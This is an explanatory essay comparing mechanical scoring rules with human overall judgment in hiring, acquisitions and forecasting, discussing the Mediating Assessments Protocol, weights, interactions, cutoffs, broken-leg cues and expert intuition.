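The evidence supports adding an overall rating to the rule as one more score, provided that the rating has some validity of its own and a limited weight. Ganzach and colleagues found that a rule and a global judgment together predicted best, and Kahneman reports the same of the army. Letting the overall rating decide amounts to human aggregation, which did worse than the rule in Ganzach and colleagues' data and in most of the comparisons that Kuncel and colleagues collected. The most favourable result for this approach is Kahneman's finding that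 the final rating did as well as the sum of the scores, but the army did not let the rating decide. The protocol for strategic decisions in the 2019 article goes further than the army's formula by ending with an overall judgment.

A formula limits the damage a mistaken impression can do, because the impression's weight is set before anyone meets the candidate. Kahneman conjectures that interviews make medical school admissions less accurate when the interviewers also make the final decision, because they are overconfident in their impressions and give them too much weight.

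The weight given to the overall impression can still change who gets the job. In Meijer and colleagues' example, candidate 1 averages 3.75 on the four attribute scores and gets 3 for overall impression, while candidate 2 averages 3.25 and gets 3.5. Candidate 1 stays ahead if the impression counts as a fifth score. If it counts as much as the other four scores together, as in the army's formula, both candidates score 3.375. The employer should choose the weight before the interviews, or it will be tempted to pick the one that favours the person it likes.

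The weight an overall impression gets also depends on whether the attribute scores are summed or averaged. Suppose six attribute scores and the impression all have the same standard deviation, and the attribute scores correlate .30 with each other. The sum of the attribute scores then has a standard deviation nearly four times that of the impression, so adding the impression to the sum gives it only about a quarter of the sum's weight. The average has a standard deviation about two thirds that of the impression, so averaging the two gives the impression about one and a half times the weight of the average score. An employer who wants the impression and the combined attribute score to count equally has to standardise both first.

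Kahneman gives different advice to someone who hires alone. They should choose about six attributes, score each from 1 to 5, and hire the candidate with the highest total, even if they like another one better. They should skip the "close your eyes" rating because they make the final decision themselves. In the army, interviewers handed over their ratings and a formula combined them. When a manager scores the candidates, forms the impression and also makes the offer, nobody can stop them from giving the impression too much weight.

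## Why do Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony leave the last step to judgment?

Kahneman tells a manager who hires alone to add up the scores and take the candidate with the highest total. In their 2019 article, Lovallo, Kahneman and Sibony advise a board of directors to score a strategic option, such as a company to buy or a site for a factory, one attribute at a time, as if it were a job candidate. But they want the board to finish with an overall judgment, and they advise against giving the attributes explicit weights. They call the method the Mediating Assessments Protocol, after the attribute scores, or "mediating assessments", that come between the raw facts and the verdict.

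### An acquisition under the protocol

Suppose a large company is considering buying a competitor. The team investigating the target first lists a handful of attributes that would separate a good deal from a bad one, such as extra sales, cost savings, hidden liabilities, the quality of the target's managers and how well the two firms' cultures fit. A normal report to the board already has a chapter on each of these, so the list takes little extra work.

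The team then ends each chapter by rating how strongly the evidence in it counts for or against the deal, "leaving aside how important this topic is to the overall decision". They may use only the facts in that chapter, so an exciting sales forecast can't raise the rating for management. In a Washington Post interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, Sibony suggests giving the attributes to different people, for example letting a personnel specialist rate the managers.

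At the board meeting, the directors go through the chapters in order. They consider each proposed rating, first individually and then as a group, and accept or change it. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until the board has settled every rating, unless someone finds a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud. The directors then review all the ratings, discuss the acquisition and vote.

The book *Noise* describes a slightly fuller version of the protocol. According to the steps quoted in a forum post, *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, raters should take an "outside view" whenever possible, starting from what happened in similar cases, such as how much other mergers of this kind actually saved. Malin, who wrote a master's thesis on noise in charity evaluation, adds that the book's protocol includes a "mini-Delphi", in which people write down their own estimates, discuss them and then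 estimate again.

For decisions that recur, Lovallo and colleagues recommend percentile scores. Their example is a venture capital firm, VC Co., which keeps a list of the dozens of founders it has met. When its investment committee rates a new founder's technical skills, it asks whether she belongs with the six founders it considers the best, such as Anna, or with those in the second quartile, such as Bob. A percentile leaves less room for interpretation than a word like "strong", which readers can take as praise or as a sign of hidden doubt, depending on the impression they already have.

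People need to see a fair number of cases before they can use such a scale well. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, told 200 online workers that 1,000 job applicants had scores between 0 and 300, and asked them which fifth of the pool particular scores fell in. Workers who saw 20 scores were off by 0.84 of a fifth on average, compared with 1.14 for workers who saw only five. A venture capital firm meets enough founders to build such a scale, but a board that buys one company every five years has to rely on statistics about other companies' deals.

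### Why intuition has to wait

Kahneman told the Post that "one of the essential purposes of MAP is basically to delay intuition". People form an impression quickly and revise it slowly, and in the meantime they ask leading questions and interpret ambiguous facts to fit it. Lovallo and colleagues describe this happening in an acquisition. As enthusiasm builds, the target's attractive features take up more of the presentation and serious problems move to an appendix, so the early impression has shaped the evidence the directors see by the time they vote.

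Overall impressions are also more consistent than the facts. Sibony points out that it is much easier to decide to buy a company that looks great in every respect than one that is great on five ratings, only okay on a sixth and worrying on a seventh. Separate ratings keep the worrying one in view. Kahneman adds that groupthink is about the conclusion, so a board that delays its conclusion is less prone to groupthink.

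These steps protect the attribute scores, but delaying the verdict does less to correct another flaw that Lovallo and colleagues describe, the tendency to give vivid or recent facts too much weight. Once the ratings are on display, each director still has to weigh them in their head. The food retailer's assessors in Yu and Kuncel's study lost accuracy at this step, although they too had scored the attributes first. The danger of early impressions is a good reason to leave the verdict until last, but a board could just as well reach that verdict by adding up the scores.

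A vote has one advantage over a single person's judgment, because several people's errors partly cancel out. The average rating of Goldberg's 29 clinicians was about as accurate as equal weights, and Dawes's formula for the validity of an average implies that nine clinicians would have been enough. A board of nine might therefore match a plain sum if its directors judge as well as the clinicians did and as independently of each other.

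Discussion before the vote reduces that independence, though it may correct some errors. Hacamo (2025), in *Discussion of "Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty"*, summarises a study by Tristan Fitzgerald and Korok Ray of judges at a venture capital accelerator, a programme for young companies. Judges who scored alone favoured founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or school, but this bias largely disappeared when judges worked as a group. A board can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion if each director writes down a verdict before the final discussion.

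### Weights without data

Lovallo and colleagues give two reasons for not using explicit weights. First, executives reject weights because they make the decision mechanical and leave no room for intuition. Second, the attributes may interact, so that the value of one depends on another. Lovallo and colleagues also don't want the board to treat all attributes equally, because some are make-or-break. For example, it hardly matters how little a new technology costs if it doesn't work.

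Dawes's view of what experts do well implies that the directors should supply the ratings and a formula should add them up. The protocol instead has the directors both rate the attributes and combine the ratings. A formula can be used without past data, as the choice of a bullet in Denver showed. If the directors think some attributes matter more than others, they can rank them and use McClelland's rank weights.

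Kuncel, Klieger and Ones (2014) also favour rules, but in *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* they recommend using an algorithm to narrow the field and then having a person choose among the candidates it rates highly. Wang and colleagues even cite *Noise* for the claim that simple fixed rules often match or beat human aggregation.

Directors who refuse to set weights still use them, because anyone who prefers one mixed set of ratings to another has given some attributes priority. Suppose a board can afford one of two companies and has rated both from 1 to 5, with 5 always the best score:

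| | Rank weight | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Quality of managers | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cost savings | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Freedom from hidden liabilities | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cultural fit | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Plain sum** | | **17** | **18** |
| **Sum with rank weights** | | **55** | **51** |

Company B wins if the attributes count equally, and company A wins if sales matter most and culture least. Two directors can agree on all ten ratings and still vote differently. Under the protocol they may never find out why, because nobody has to say how much culture counts. If they had to agree on how to rank the attributes before the investigation began, they would argue about culture before they knew which company the answer would favor.

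### Can a formula handle interactions?

A formula can include an interaction if somebody can describe it. If the value of a deal depends on the possible savings multiplied by the managers' ability to achieve them, the board can multiply those two ratings. Adding them instead loses little. When two unrelated ratings are equally likely to take any value from 1 to 5, their sum correlates .95 with their product. If the scale runs from 0 to 4, so that a zero on either rating makes the deal worthless, the correlation is still .89.

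An attribute that can count either for or against a target is more of a problem. A target that sells the same products as the buyer is attractive if the buyer wants to close duplicate factories, and unattractive if it wants new kinds of customers. But the board should know which it wants before it looks at any target, and can decide then whether overlap counts for or against.

The remaining possibility is interactions that directors notice only when they see all the ratings together. If experts were good at using these interactions, C in the lens model would be high, but it was low for Goldberg's clinicians and in Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks with experts. C also includes any other useful knowledge the experts had, so skilled use of interactions can't have contributed much in those tasks. Acquisitions might be different, but Lovallo and colleagues give no evidence that they are.

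The best data on interactions in investment decisions come from a Chicago venture capital fund. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied 366 young companies that the fund had scored on team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or further funding. Companies in the top two fifths for both product and market were much more likely to raise at least $10 million later. Picking companies by this test would have worked slightly better than the fund's own choices.

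Jang and Kaplan see this as a sign that attributes interact. However, a company that scores high on both product and market also has a high sum, so a formula that only adds would favour it too. To show an interaction, they would need evidence that such companies do better than the sum of the two scores predicts. They also tried several combinations on the same companies, so the test might do worse on new ones.

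### Make-or-break attributes as a rule

A board can write a make-or-break attribute into a fixed rule by giving it a minimum score, c:

If x₁ < c, reject. Otherwise S = x₂ + x₃ + … + xₖ

Suppose x₁ is the rating for whether a new technology works. A technology rated 1 on x₁ and 5 on four other attributes has a plain sum of 21, so it beats one rated 4 on all five, which has 20. A cutoff of c = 3 rejects the first technology whatever its other ratings. Wang and colleagues mention that universities often filter applicants this way, using minimum test scores and grades. Make-or-break attributes are therefore a good reason to avoid a plain sum, but a fixed rule can still handle them.

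The protocol already comes close to using such a rule, because Lovallo and colleagues tell the board to evaluate make-or-break attributes first. But they don't ask the board to write down the failing score in advance, so a board that has grown fond of a technology may decide that a 2 is good enough.

When a rule sets minimum scores, a small error near the cutoff can reverse the decision. Suppose ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of half a point, and a sound target deserves a score half a point above the minimum. It will fail by mistake 16 per cent of the time. If it has to pass five such tests, and the errors are independent, it will fail at least one of them 58 per cent of the time. A board should therefore set minimum scores only for the one or two attributes that can ruin a deal.

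Many one-off decisions need another cutoff, for the total score. An employer can hire the candidate with the highest total, but a board with a single target has to decide whether to buy at all, and it can't decide that from a total of 17 out of 25 alone. The board has no past data for setting the cutoff. This is a better argument for a final judgment than interactions are, though Lovallo and colleagues don't make it. The board can avoid part of the problem by rating its alternatives, such as building its own factory or keeping the money, on similar attributes and comparing the totals. It can also choose a minimum total before the investigation starts. That choice is a judgment too, but the directors would make it before anyone had become attached to the deal.

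### Will executives accept a formula?

Malin reports that *Noise* leaves the last step to judgment because people often won't go along with a process that ends in a calculation. *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* cites surveys, some fairly old, suggesting that even psychologists rarely combine scores by rule. If the protocol brought half the benefit of a formula but three times as many boards adopted it, it would do more good overall.

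Nobody seems to have measured either number. The argument also applies only to boards that would refuse a formula, so it gives a board willing to use one no reason to vote instead.

Some executives have had to accept weights. One reader who commented on the 2019 article has long advised British public bodies on large contracts, including joint ventures and outsourcing deals, for which procurement rules required explicit weights. Senior managers and politicians objected that this reduced their expertise to a simple formula, but the reader says the approach works and many of the resulting ventures have lasted a long time. This is one adviser's opinion of their own work, but the decisions were large and varied, much like those the protocol is meant for. Resistance can also weaken. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021) found in *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use* that teaching people about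 decision rules made them use the rules more.

Kahneman's compromise with the army interviewers would also suit a board. Each director could give the deal an overall score after the ratings, and that score would count toward the total with a weight fixed beforehand. The formula would be harder to enforce, because a board has to impose it on itself, whereas the army could impose its formula on the interviewers.

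### Has anyone tested the protocol?

Lovallo and colleagues base their case largely on job interviews, including the army's. The army could check its method on several hundred similar recruits, but a company makes few acquisitions, each is different, and it can take years to tell whether one has succeeded. Kahneman and Sibony told the Post that this makes it very hard to get quantifiable evidence that the protocol works. If the protocol raised the share of successful acquisitions from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 acquisitions with it and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

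The article's evidence from VC Co. consists of impressions from members of the firm. They said that the protocol saved time, and they pointed to several investments where they thought it had led to a distinctly better decision. Lovallo and colleagues say that quantitative effects "will take years to assess". The University of Sydney's business school was less careful, promising "a better decision every time" on its website, Sydney Business Insights.

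No controlled test of the whole protocol seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest is a randomised trial in *Smarter Systems*, a report by Village Capital, which trains and funds start-ups. In eight training programmes, founders scored each other's companies on eight categories, and the two highest-scoring companies in each programme received an investment. As in the protocol, people scored separate categories, but the scores determined the investments without a final vote.

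One group of founders also had to decide how much each category would count before they scored anyone. In addition, they considered both risks and growth for every company and rated how well each team had improved its business. In this group, the scores of companies with at least one woman founder rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation, five times as much as in the other group and enough to move such a company from fifth place to fourth. The trial shows that people evaluating investments can set weights in advance. The effect of the weights is unknown because the group made three changes at once, and because Village Capital measured differences in scores between men's and women's companies, not which companies later succeeded.

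The Chicago fund probably had some skill at making the final judgment. Of the companies it scored and backed, 32 per cent went on to raise at least $10 million, compared with 15 per cent of those it scored and turned down. The fund's investment may have helped a little, but it was usually small. The companies it backed stood out most on their team scores, which did not predict raising $10 million once Jang and Kaplan allowed for the other scores. They conclude that the fund gave the team too much weight. That conclusion is shaky, because the team score no longer clearly predicted the fund's choices after they allowed for industry and date.

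Jang and Kaplan did not compare the fund's choices with a plain sum of its four scores, which would have tested the last step of the protocol. A firm like VC Co. could make this comparison without an experiment by writing down the sum before each vote, tracking the companies it turns down as well as the ones it backs, and checking after some years whether the sums or the votes had predicted better.

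## When does a person know something the rule does not?

If a firm records both its summed scores and its partners' votes, it might find after some years that the votes predicted better. That would mean the partners knew something the sum left out. Such knowledge, called C in the lens model, averaged only .17 in tasks with experts, but it may be much higher in a few kinds of work.

### Broken legs

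Suppose a formula accurately predicts whether people will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who learns that one of them is in a cast with a broken thigh bone should ignore the formula and predict that the person won't go. The example comes from Meehl, and psychologists now use the term *broken-leg cue* for any rare, decisive fact that the rule leaves out. A formula can't list all such facts in advance because there is no end to the events that might intervene, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in a 1989 article, which the philosophers Bishop and Trout quote in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*. Most such events are also too rare for anyone to estimate a weight from past cases.

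The value of having an observer watch for broken legs depends on how common they are and how often the observer sees one that isn't there. Say the formula predicts a cinema visit for 1,000 people. Five have a broken leg and stay at home, and 80 per cent of the other 995 go. An observer who spots all five corrects five errors. But the observer may also predict that some people will stay in because they look tired, when looking tired has no bearing on whether they go. Those predictions will be right 20 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the formula's, so each false broken leg reduces the number of correct predictions by 0.6 on average.

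In general, let p be the share of cases with a real broken leg, h the share of these that the observer spots, f the share of ordinary cases in which the observer wrongly sees one, and a the formula's accuracy in ordinary cases. The share of correct predictions then changes by

p·h − (1 − p)·f·(2a − 1)

The table gives the change in correct predictions per 1,000 for an observer who spots every real broken leg, when a is .80.

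| Real broken legs per 1,000 | False ones in 0.5% of ordinary cases | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −5 | −11 | −29 |
| 5 | +2 | −1 | −7 | −25 |
| 20 | +17 | +14 | +8 | −9 |

An observer who spots five real broken legs can act on up to eight false ones without doing worse than the formula. An observer who never sees a false one raises accuracy by only half a percentage point, so broken legs can't explain a large advantage for human judgment unless they are fairly common. False ones also do more harm when the formula is good. If it were right only 60 per cent of the time in ordinary cases, each false one would lose .2 correct predictions, and the observer could act on 25 without doing worse than the formula.

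The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A board that overlooks accounting fraud may lose the whole purchase price, but if it wrongly suspects fraud, it loses one good deal. The board can therefore accept many false alarms, which supports the exception that Lovallo and colleagues make for deal-breakers.

According to Bishop and Trout, people usually see more "broken legs", or good reasons to depart from a rule, than there are. The two make an exception for experts who depart from a rule because of a theory that has predicted well. Everyone understands why a broken thigh bone keeps people at home. Similarly, doctors understand why a blood test, a graded tissue sample and a scan, three of the four variables in one formula, help predict the extent of prostate cancer. A doctor who knows that an infection has distorted the blood test has a good reason to distrust the formula's result.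 Bishop and Trout contrast this with the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which predicts violent reoffending from twelve facts, such as age at the time of the offence and problems at elementary school. No well-confirmed theory explains why most of these facts improve the prediction, so an official who feels that the guide doesn't fit a particular prisoner has a much weaker reason to distrust it.

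### Information outside the scores

People may also have ordinary information that the rule lacks, such as a manager's knowledge that a rival is about to close a shop. The best evidence that such information can help is Blattberg and Hoch's *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). In all five business forecasting situations they studied, combining managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models worked better than using either alone. On average, the combination explained .09 more of the variance than the better of the two, a 16 per cent improvement. The gain persisted on new cases.

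These figures imply that the better single forecast explained roughly 56 per cent of the variance (a correlation of about .75) and the combination 65 per cent (about .81). By Dunlap's formula, the combination puts 80 of every 100 pairs in the right order, compared with 77 for the better single forecast. If the model was the better single forecast, the managers' C must have been about .45, far above the average for experts in lens model studies.

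The article's subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager", refers to a plain average of the two forecasts, which Blattberg and Hoch also assessed. Such an average is a fixed rule. As with an interviewer's overall rating, the manager's forecast can help even if it is worse than the model's. Suppose neither forecast is too high or too low on average, the model's errors have a standard deviation of s, the manager's have a standard deviation of t, and the errors correlate r. The errors of the average then have a variance of

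(s² + t² + 2rst) / 4

This is smaller than the model's own s² if t² + 2rst is less than 3s². If the errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the model alone as long as the manager's errors are less than 1.73 times as large as the model's. That limit falls to 1.30 if the errors correlate .5 and to 1.11 if they correlate .8.

Errors are likely to overlap when the manager and the model use the same facts. Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?*, split an expert's forecast into parts:

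expert's forecast = α + β × (model's forecast) + I

I stands for intuition, which covers everything else that moves the expert's forecast from case to case. In a survey that Legerstee and colleagues cite, managers said they took recent sales figures into account even though they knew the model already used them. A manager who does this may count the same information twice and overreact to one good month.

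According to Legerstee and colleagues, several early case studies, including Blattberg and Hoch's, found that judgment generally improved forecasts. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found the same for most macroeconomic forecasts. Later results are mixed.

Extra information helped college counsellors much less. Pollock reproduces Meehl's account of a study by Melton, in which 14 counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students. Besides the two numbers that a formula used, the counsellors had several other questionnaires and tests and an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. The formula's average error was significantly smaller than theirs. Eleven counsellors did worse than the formula, and the other three beat it by margins that could be due to chance. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office had the school rank and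 examination scores that a formula used, and also read letters of recommendation and students' reasons for coming to Harvard. The predictions of all three and of the formula had validities in the .60s, and the formula ranked second of the four.

But these studies compared people with a formula, while Blattberg and Hoch measured what people added to one. Melton's counsellors may have learned something useful in the interviews but lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained. Combining their predictions with the formula's by a fixed weight might have recovered what they learned. The information may also differ in value. A large order directly changes next month's sales, while a letter of recommendation may add little to the school record in predicting a student's future grades.

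Even subjective information can go into a formula as a rating. Bishop and Trout give the example of Dunham and Meltzer, who in 1946 used a formula to predict how long psychiatric patients would stay in hospital. The formula included clinicians' ratings of how well the patients understood their condition, and it predicted better than the clinicians did.

### Interactions and cut-offs

A weighted sum gives a point on one attribute the same value whatever the other scores are, but experts often don't. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors. For both brokers, the effect of one factor depended substantially on others. This finding doesn't establish whether judging that way made them more accurate.

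How much accuracy a sum loses by ignoring an interaction depends on the shape of the interaction. In an example from Bishop and Trout, a diet takes off half a pound a week and an exercise programme takes off three quarters. If people who do both lose 1.5 pounds a week, they lose a quarter of a pound more than the two effects added together. The first row of the table shows this case. The other rows show outcomes that are either 0 or 1, and every row assumes equal numbers of people in each of the four groups.

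| Type of interaction | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Variance the best weighted sum explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra benefit from having both | 0 | .5 | .75 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Each helps only without the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In the first three rows, adding an attribute never makes the outcome worse. These interactions are *monotone*, and a sum can approximate them. (Bishop and Trout wrongly exclude the extra benefit in the first row.) When both attributes are necessary, the sum does not explain a third of the variance, but it still ranks people with both above everyone else, which is what an employer choosing one candidate needs.

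In the last row, a weighted sum fails completely. A forceful manager might do well with a team of beginners and badly with a team of veterans, while a hesitant manager does the reverse. If half the managers are forceful and half the teams are beginners, neither attribute alone predicts how well a manager will do. Someone who understands this pattern will beat any weighted sum of the two attributes, but they can also score how well the manager fits the team and add that score to the rule.

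Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, argue that experts rely too much on interactions. They call a rule *configural* if the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another, as when a graduate school considers only applicants with both a grade average above 3.0 and a GRE score above 1200. As Hambrick (1998) summarises their argument, such rules spare experts the work of weighing one score against another, and they make good stories. In one example, a woman hallucinated a raven beside her husband's head and mentioned Edgar Allan Poe's poem about one. A clinical psychologist concluded that she imagined dying or leaving him, like Lenore in the poem. Such a story would be much harder to tell if the raven and her knowledge of Poe were weighted separately.

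Experts can also use interactions to explain almost any result afterwards. Six attributes form 15 pairs. If no pair really interacts and a researcher tests each at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" interaction is still about 54 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. An expert searching through remembered cases has no set threshold to limit such false positives.

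The cut-offs in configural rules also lose information, because a candidate just above the line counts the same as the best in the pool. If scores follow a bell curve and the outcome rises steadily with them, splitting the scores at the median into "good" and "bad" leaves only about 80 per cent of their validity, for example .24 instead of .30. The exception is make-or-break attributes, where the outcome drops sharply below a certain score.

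Interactions can be more complicated than these. Dawes, Faust and Meehl imagine a supermarket that calculates the bill from the logarithm of the meat price and the square root of the vegetable price. Nobody would expect customers to estimate that bill by eye more accurately than an ordinary one. If experts know that attributes combine in a complicated way, they have even more reason to write the formula down.

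### Changed conditions

A rule can go out of date. Kahneman wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admires expert intuition and is sceptical of formal methods. They agree that an algorithm is suitable only if changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete, and that people must keep checking that this is still true.

Yu and Kuncel point out that a sum of attribute scores still works well when the best weights change, as long as none changes sign. Suppose a retailer fits weights of 3, 2 and 1 for its managers' ability, leadership and tact, and the job then changes so that the best weights are 1, 2 and 3. If the attributes correlate .5 with each other, scores from the old weights still correlate .92 with scores from the new weights. An unweighted sum correlates .98 with the optimally weighted scores both before and after the change. If the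 attributes are uncorrelated, the correlation falls to .71 for the old weights and .93 for the unweighted sum.

Some attributes may stop mattering. If one of three equally important attributes becomes irrelevant, the sum of all three still correlates .94 with the sum of the two that matter when the attributes correlate .5 with each other, and .82 when they are uncorrelated. An attribute's sign can also reverse. Long service with one employer might be a sign of reliability in a stable industry and of outdated skills after new technology arrives. Someone who understands why the attribute used to predict performance may notice the reversal years before enough new cases accumulate to show it. The employer should then change the rule for everyone, since the reason applies to every candidate.

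Yu and Kuncel's reply concerns how well a formula ranks cases, but a ranking can stay accurate while the overall level of risk changes. In a recession, a bank's formula may still rank borrowers correctly even though every borrower's risk of default has doubled. If the bank approves anyone with a predicted risk below 5 per cent, it will now lend to people whose true risk is nearly 10 per cent. Someone has to notice the change and move the cut-off. Kahneman and Klein warn that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so the bank can't assume that its staff will notice.

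Changed conditions don't automatically favour human judgment over a rule, because people's experience also comes from the past. Bishop and Trout discuss whether to use VRAG to judge violent offenders in India. Researchers developed VRAG mainly on violent psychiatric patients at one Canadian institution. It had worked on other groups, including criminals in the United States, but Bishop and Trout knew of no test in India. They argue that VRAG in India should be compared with unaided judgment in India, and that the method with the better record elsewhere is the better bet. Their argument is convincing for an assessor who has just arrived from Canada, but less convincing for one who has followed hundreds of Indian offenders after release, because that assessor's experience comes from the population being judged.

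### Skill from practice and feedback

Klein came to admire experts by studying fire crew commanders. They seldom compared options. Usually they thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Kahneman's scepticism began with officer candidates whose performance he had felt sure he could predict. When the two compared their views, they found they agreed on most questions about when to trust an expert's intuition. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the same consensus in the field since the 1990s, that intuitive expertise develops only under particular conditions.

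Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern, and the expert recalls the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander can learn such cues, because a building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning and the commander has seen many fires. Stock pickers have no public cues to learn, because if there were signs that a stock was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. In Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible.

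Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. The patients did fall ill, because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between examinations.

In the article's most impressive case, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant had a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and found a range of signs, some new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a single scoring formula for patients of all ages would have counted them as evidence against infection. The researchers turned the list into a training programme for new nurses. The nurses knew something that no existing rule contained,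 but once the signs were written down, someone could have built a scoring rule from them.

No one knows whether the nurses or the fire commanders would have beaten such a rule. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion or a record of success. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that this standard is easier to meet than beating the best formula, and that experienced clinicians may predict better than novices but worse than a weighted sum. The evidence therefore shows that intuitive skill exists, but not that it outperforms a rule using the same cues.

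Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to have a clear advantage over people when cues are either weak or nearly perfect. Statistics can detect weak cues, and a formula applies them consistently. When cues are nearly perfect, as in running an airport's automatic trains, people fail because their attention occasionally lapses. Between these extremes, a person with enough practice should be able to compete with an algorithm. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a field where cues predict outcomes fairly well, which fits Sanders and colleagues' finding that diagnostic rules have no general advantage over doctors.

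Hiring and admissions are much less favourable settings for developing expertise. James Shanteau reviewed research on the professions in 1992 and found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, among others. He found that experienced personnel selectors, college admissions officers and clinical psychologists performed poorly. Employers have weak cues and get slow feedback. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .30 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 85 cases, which would take 85 years for an employer who makes one hire a year. Detecting a correlation of .80 takes only about ten cases, so people can learn strong patterns from ordinary experience.

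Employers also see the work of only the people they hired. Bishop and Trout describe a senior philosopher who is proud of choosing good young colleagues by interview. Because so many applicants are good, he would probably have had impressive colleagues without interviewing anyone, but he has no comparison group to show him this. Even clear feedback may not help if people explain it away. When Thomas Gilovich asked people who bet on football to record their thoughts about the results, they spent more time on their losses than on their wins, mostly describing the flukes that had made them lose.

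In their review, Camerer and Johnson explain how experts can know so much and still predict badly. In some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students did better than novices, but the professionals did no better than the students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. Training improved prediction in these fields, but further experience didn't. Experts also tended to use less information than novices. They chose a few facts that seemed revealing in each case, and those facts were sometimes only weakly related to the outcome.

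Kahneman and Klein think people will find simple, strong cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback. Experiments by Chapman and Chapman in the 1960s suggest that expectations can prevent this. They took 45 drawings of people by patients, paired them at random with six diagnoses, and showed the pairs to psychology students. The students reported nearly the same links that clinicians claimed to see in practice, such as large eyes in drawings by paranoid patients, although the pairs contained no such links. In a later experiment with responses to inkblots, students overlooked a sign that always went with a particular trait when more plausible but useless signs were also present. They could detect it once Chapman and Chapman removed the useless signs. These results don't refute Kahneman and Klein, because the students saw each case only briefly and made no predictions that could prove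 wrong. They do suggest that people need more than exposure to many cases to find such cues.

Experts can't reliably tell from their own confidence whether they have the skill a judgment requires. Confidence often depends on how well the facts fit together, and weak facts that repeat each other fit together very well. Experts may also be skilled at only some parts of their job. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and an auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*. An interviewer who reads a candidate's mood correctly gets confirmation within minutes, and may feel equally sure about how the candidate will perform in three years.

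## What happens when people may change the rule's answer?

Experts sometimes know something that the rule leaves out, but their confidence is a poor guide to when they do. An organisation can follow the rule alone, or it can try to use the experts' knowledge without their mistakes in one of three ways. It can show people the rule's answer as advice and let them decide. It can make the rule's answer the default and let people override it within limits, for example by a few points or in a few cases. Or it can use a formula to average the person's own verdict with the rule's.

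### How much of a change to keep

Suppose a formula forecasts next month's sales of a product and a manager changes the forecast. Let d be the amount the manager adds (negative for a cut), and let e be the amount by which actual sales exceed the formula's forecast. The company can keep a share k of the change, which turns the squared error from e² into (e − kd)². Over many forecasts, the average squared error then falls by

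(2kb − k²) × average of d²

where b is the average of d × e divided by the average of d². It measures how far sales bear out the manager's changes. If sales exceed the formula's forecast by 30 units on average whenever the manager adds 100, b is .3.

The table gives the fall in squared error as a multiple of the average d². Negative numbers mean that the forecasts got worse.

| b | Keep the whole change (k = 1) | Keep half (k = .5) | Keep the best share (k = b) |
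|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −.25 | 0 |
| .25 | −.50 | 0 | +.06 |
| .50 | 0 | +.25 | +.25 |
| .75 | +.50 | +.50 | +.56 |
| 1 | +1.00 | +.75 | +1.00 |

Letting a manager change the formula's forecasts improves them only if b is above .5. At .3 the manager knows something useful but reacts too strongly, and the company would do better with the formula alone. Averaging the two forecasts keeps half of every change, so it helps whenever b is above .25, and it beats using the manager's forecast alone unless b is above .75. The average that Blattberg and Hoch assessed is therefore a cautious choice for a company that doesn't know b.

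Another option is to limit how far people may move the rule's answer. If nobody may move a forecast by more than 50 units, its error can't grow by more than 50 units, but the limit also blocks larger corrections that would have been right.

### Sales forecasts: size and direction

For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a food company, a drug company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Software produced the forecasts, and employees could change them. Employees changed 91 per cent of the forecasts at the food company but only about 8 per cent at the retailer, where four people were responsible for over 26,000 forecasts a week.

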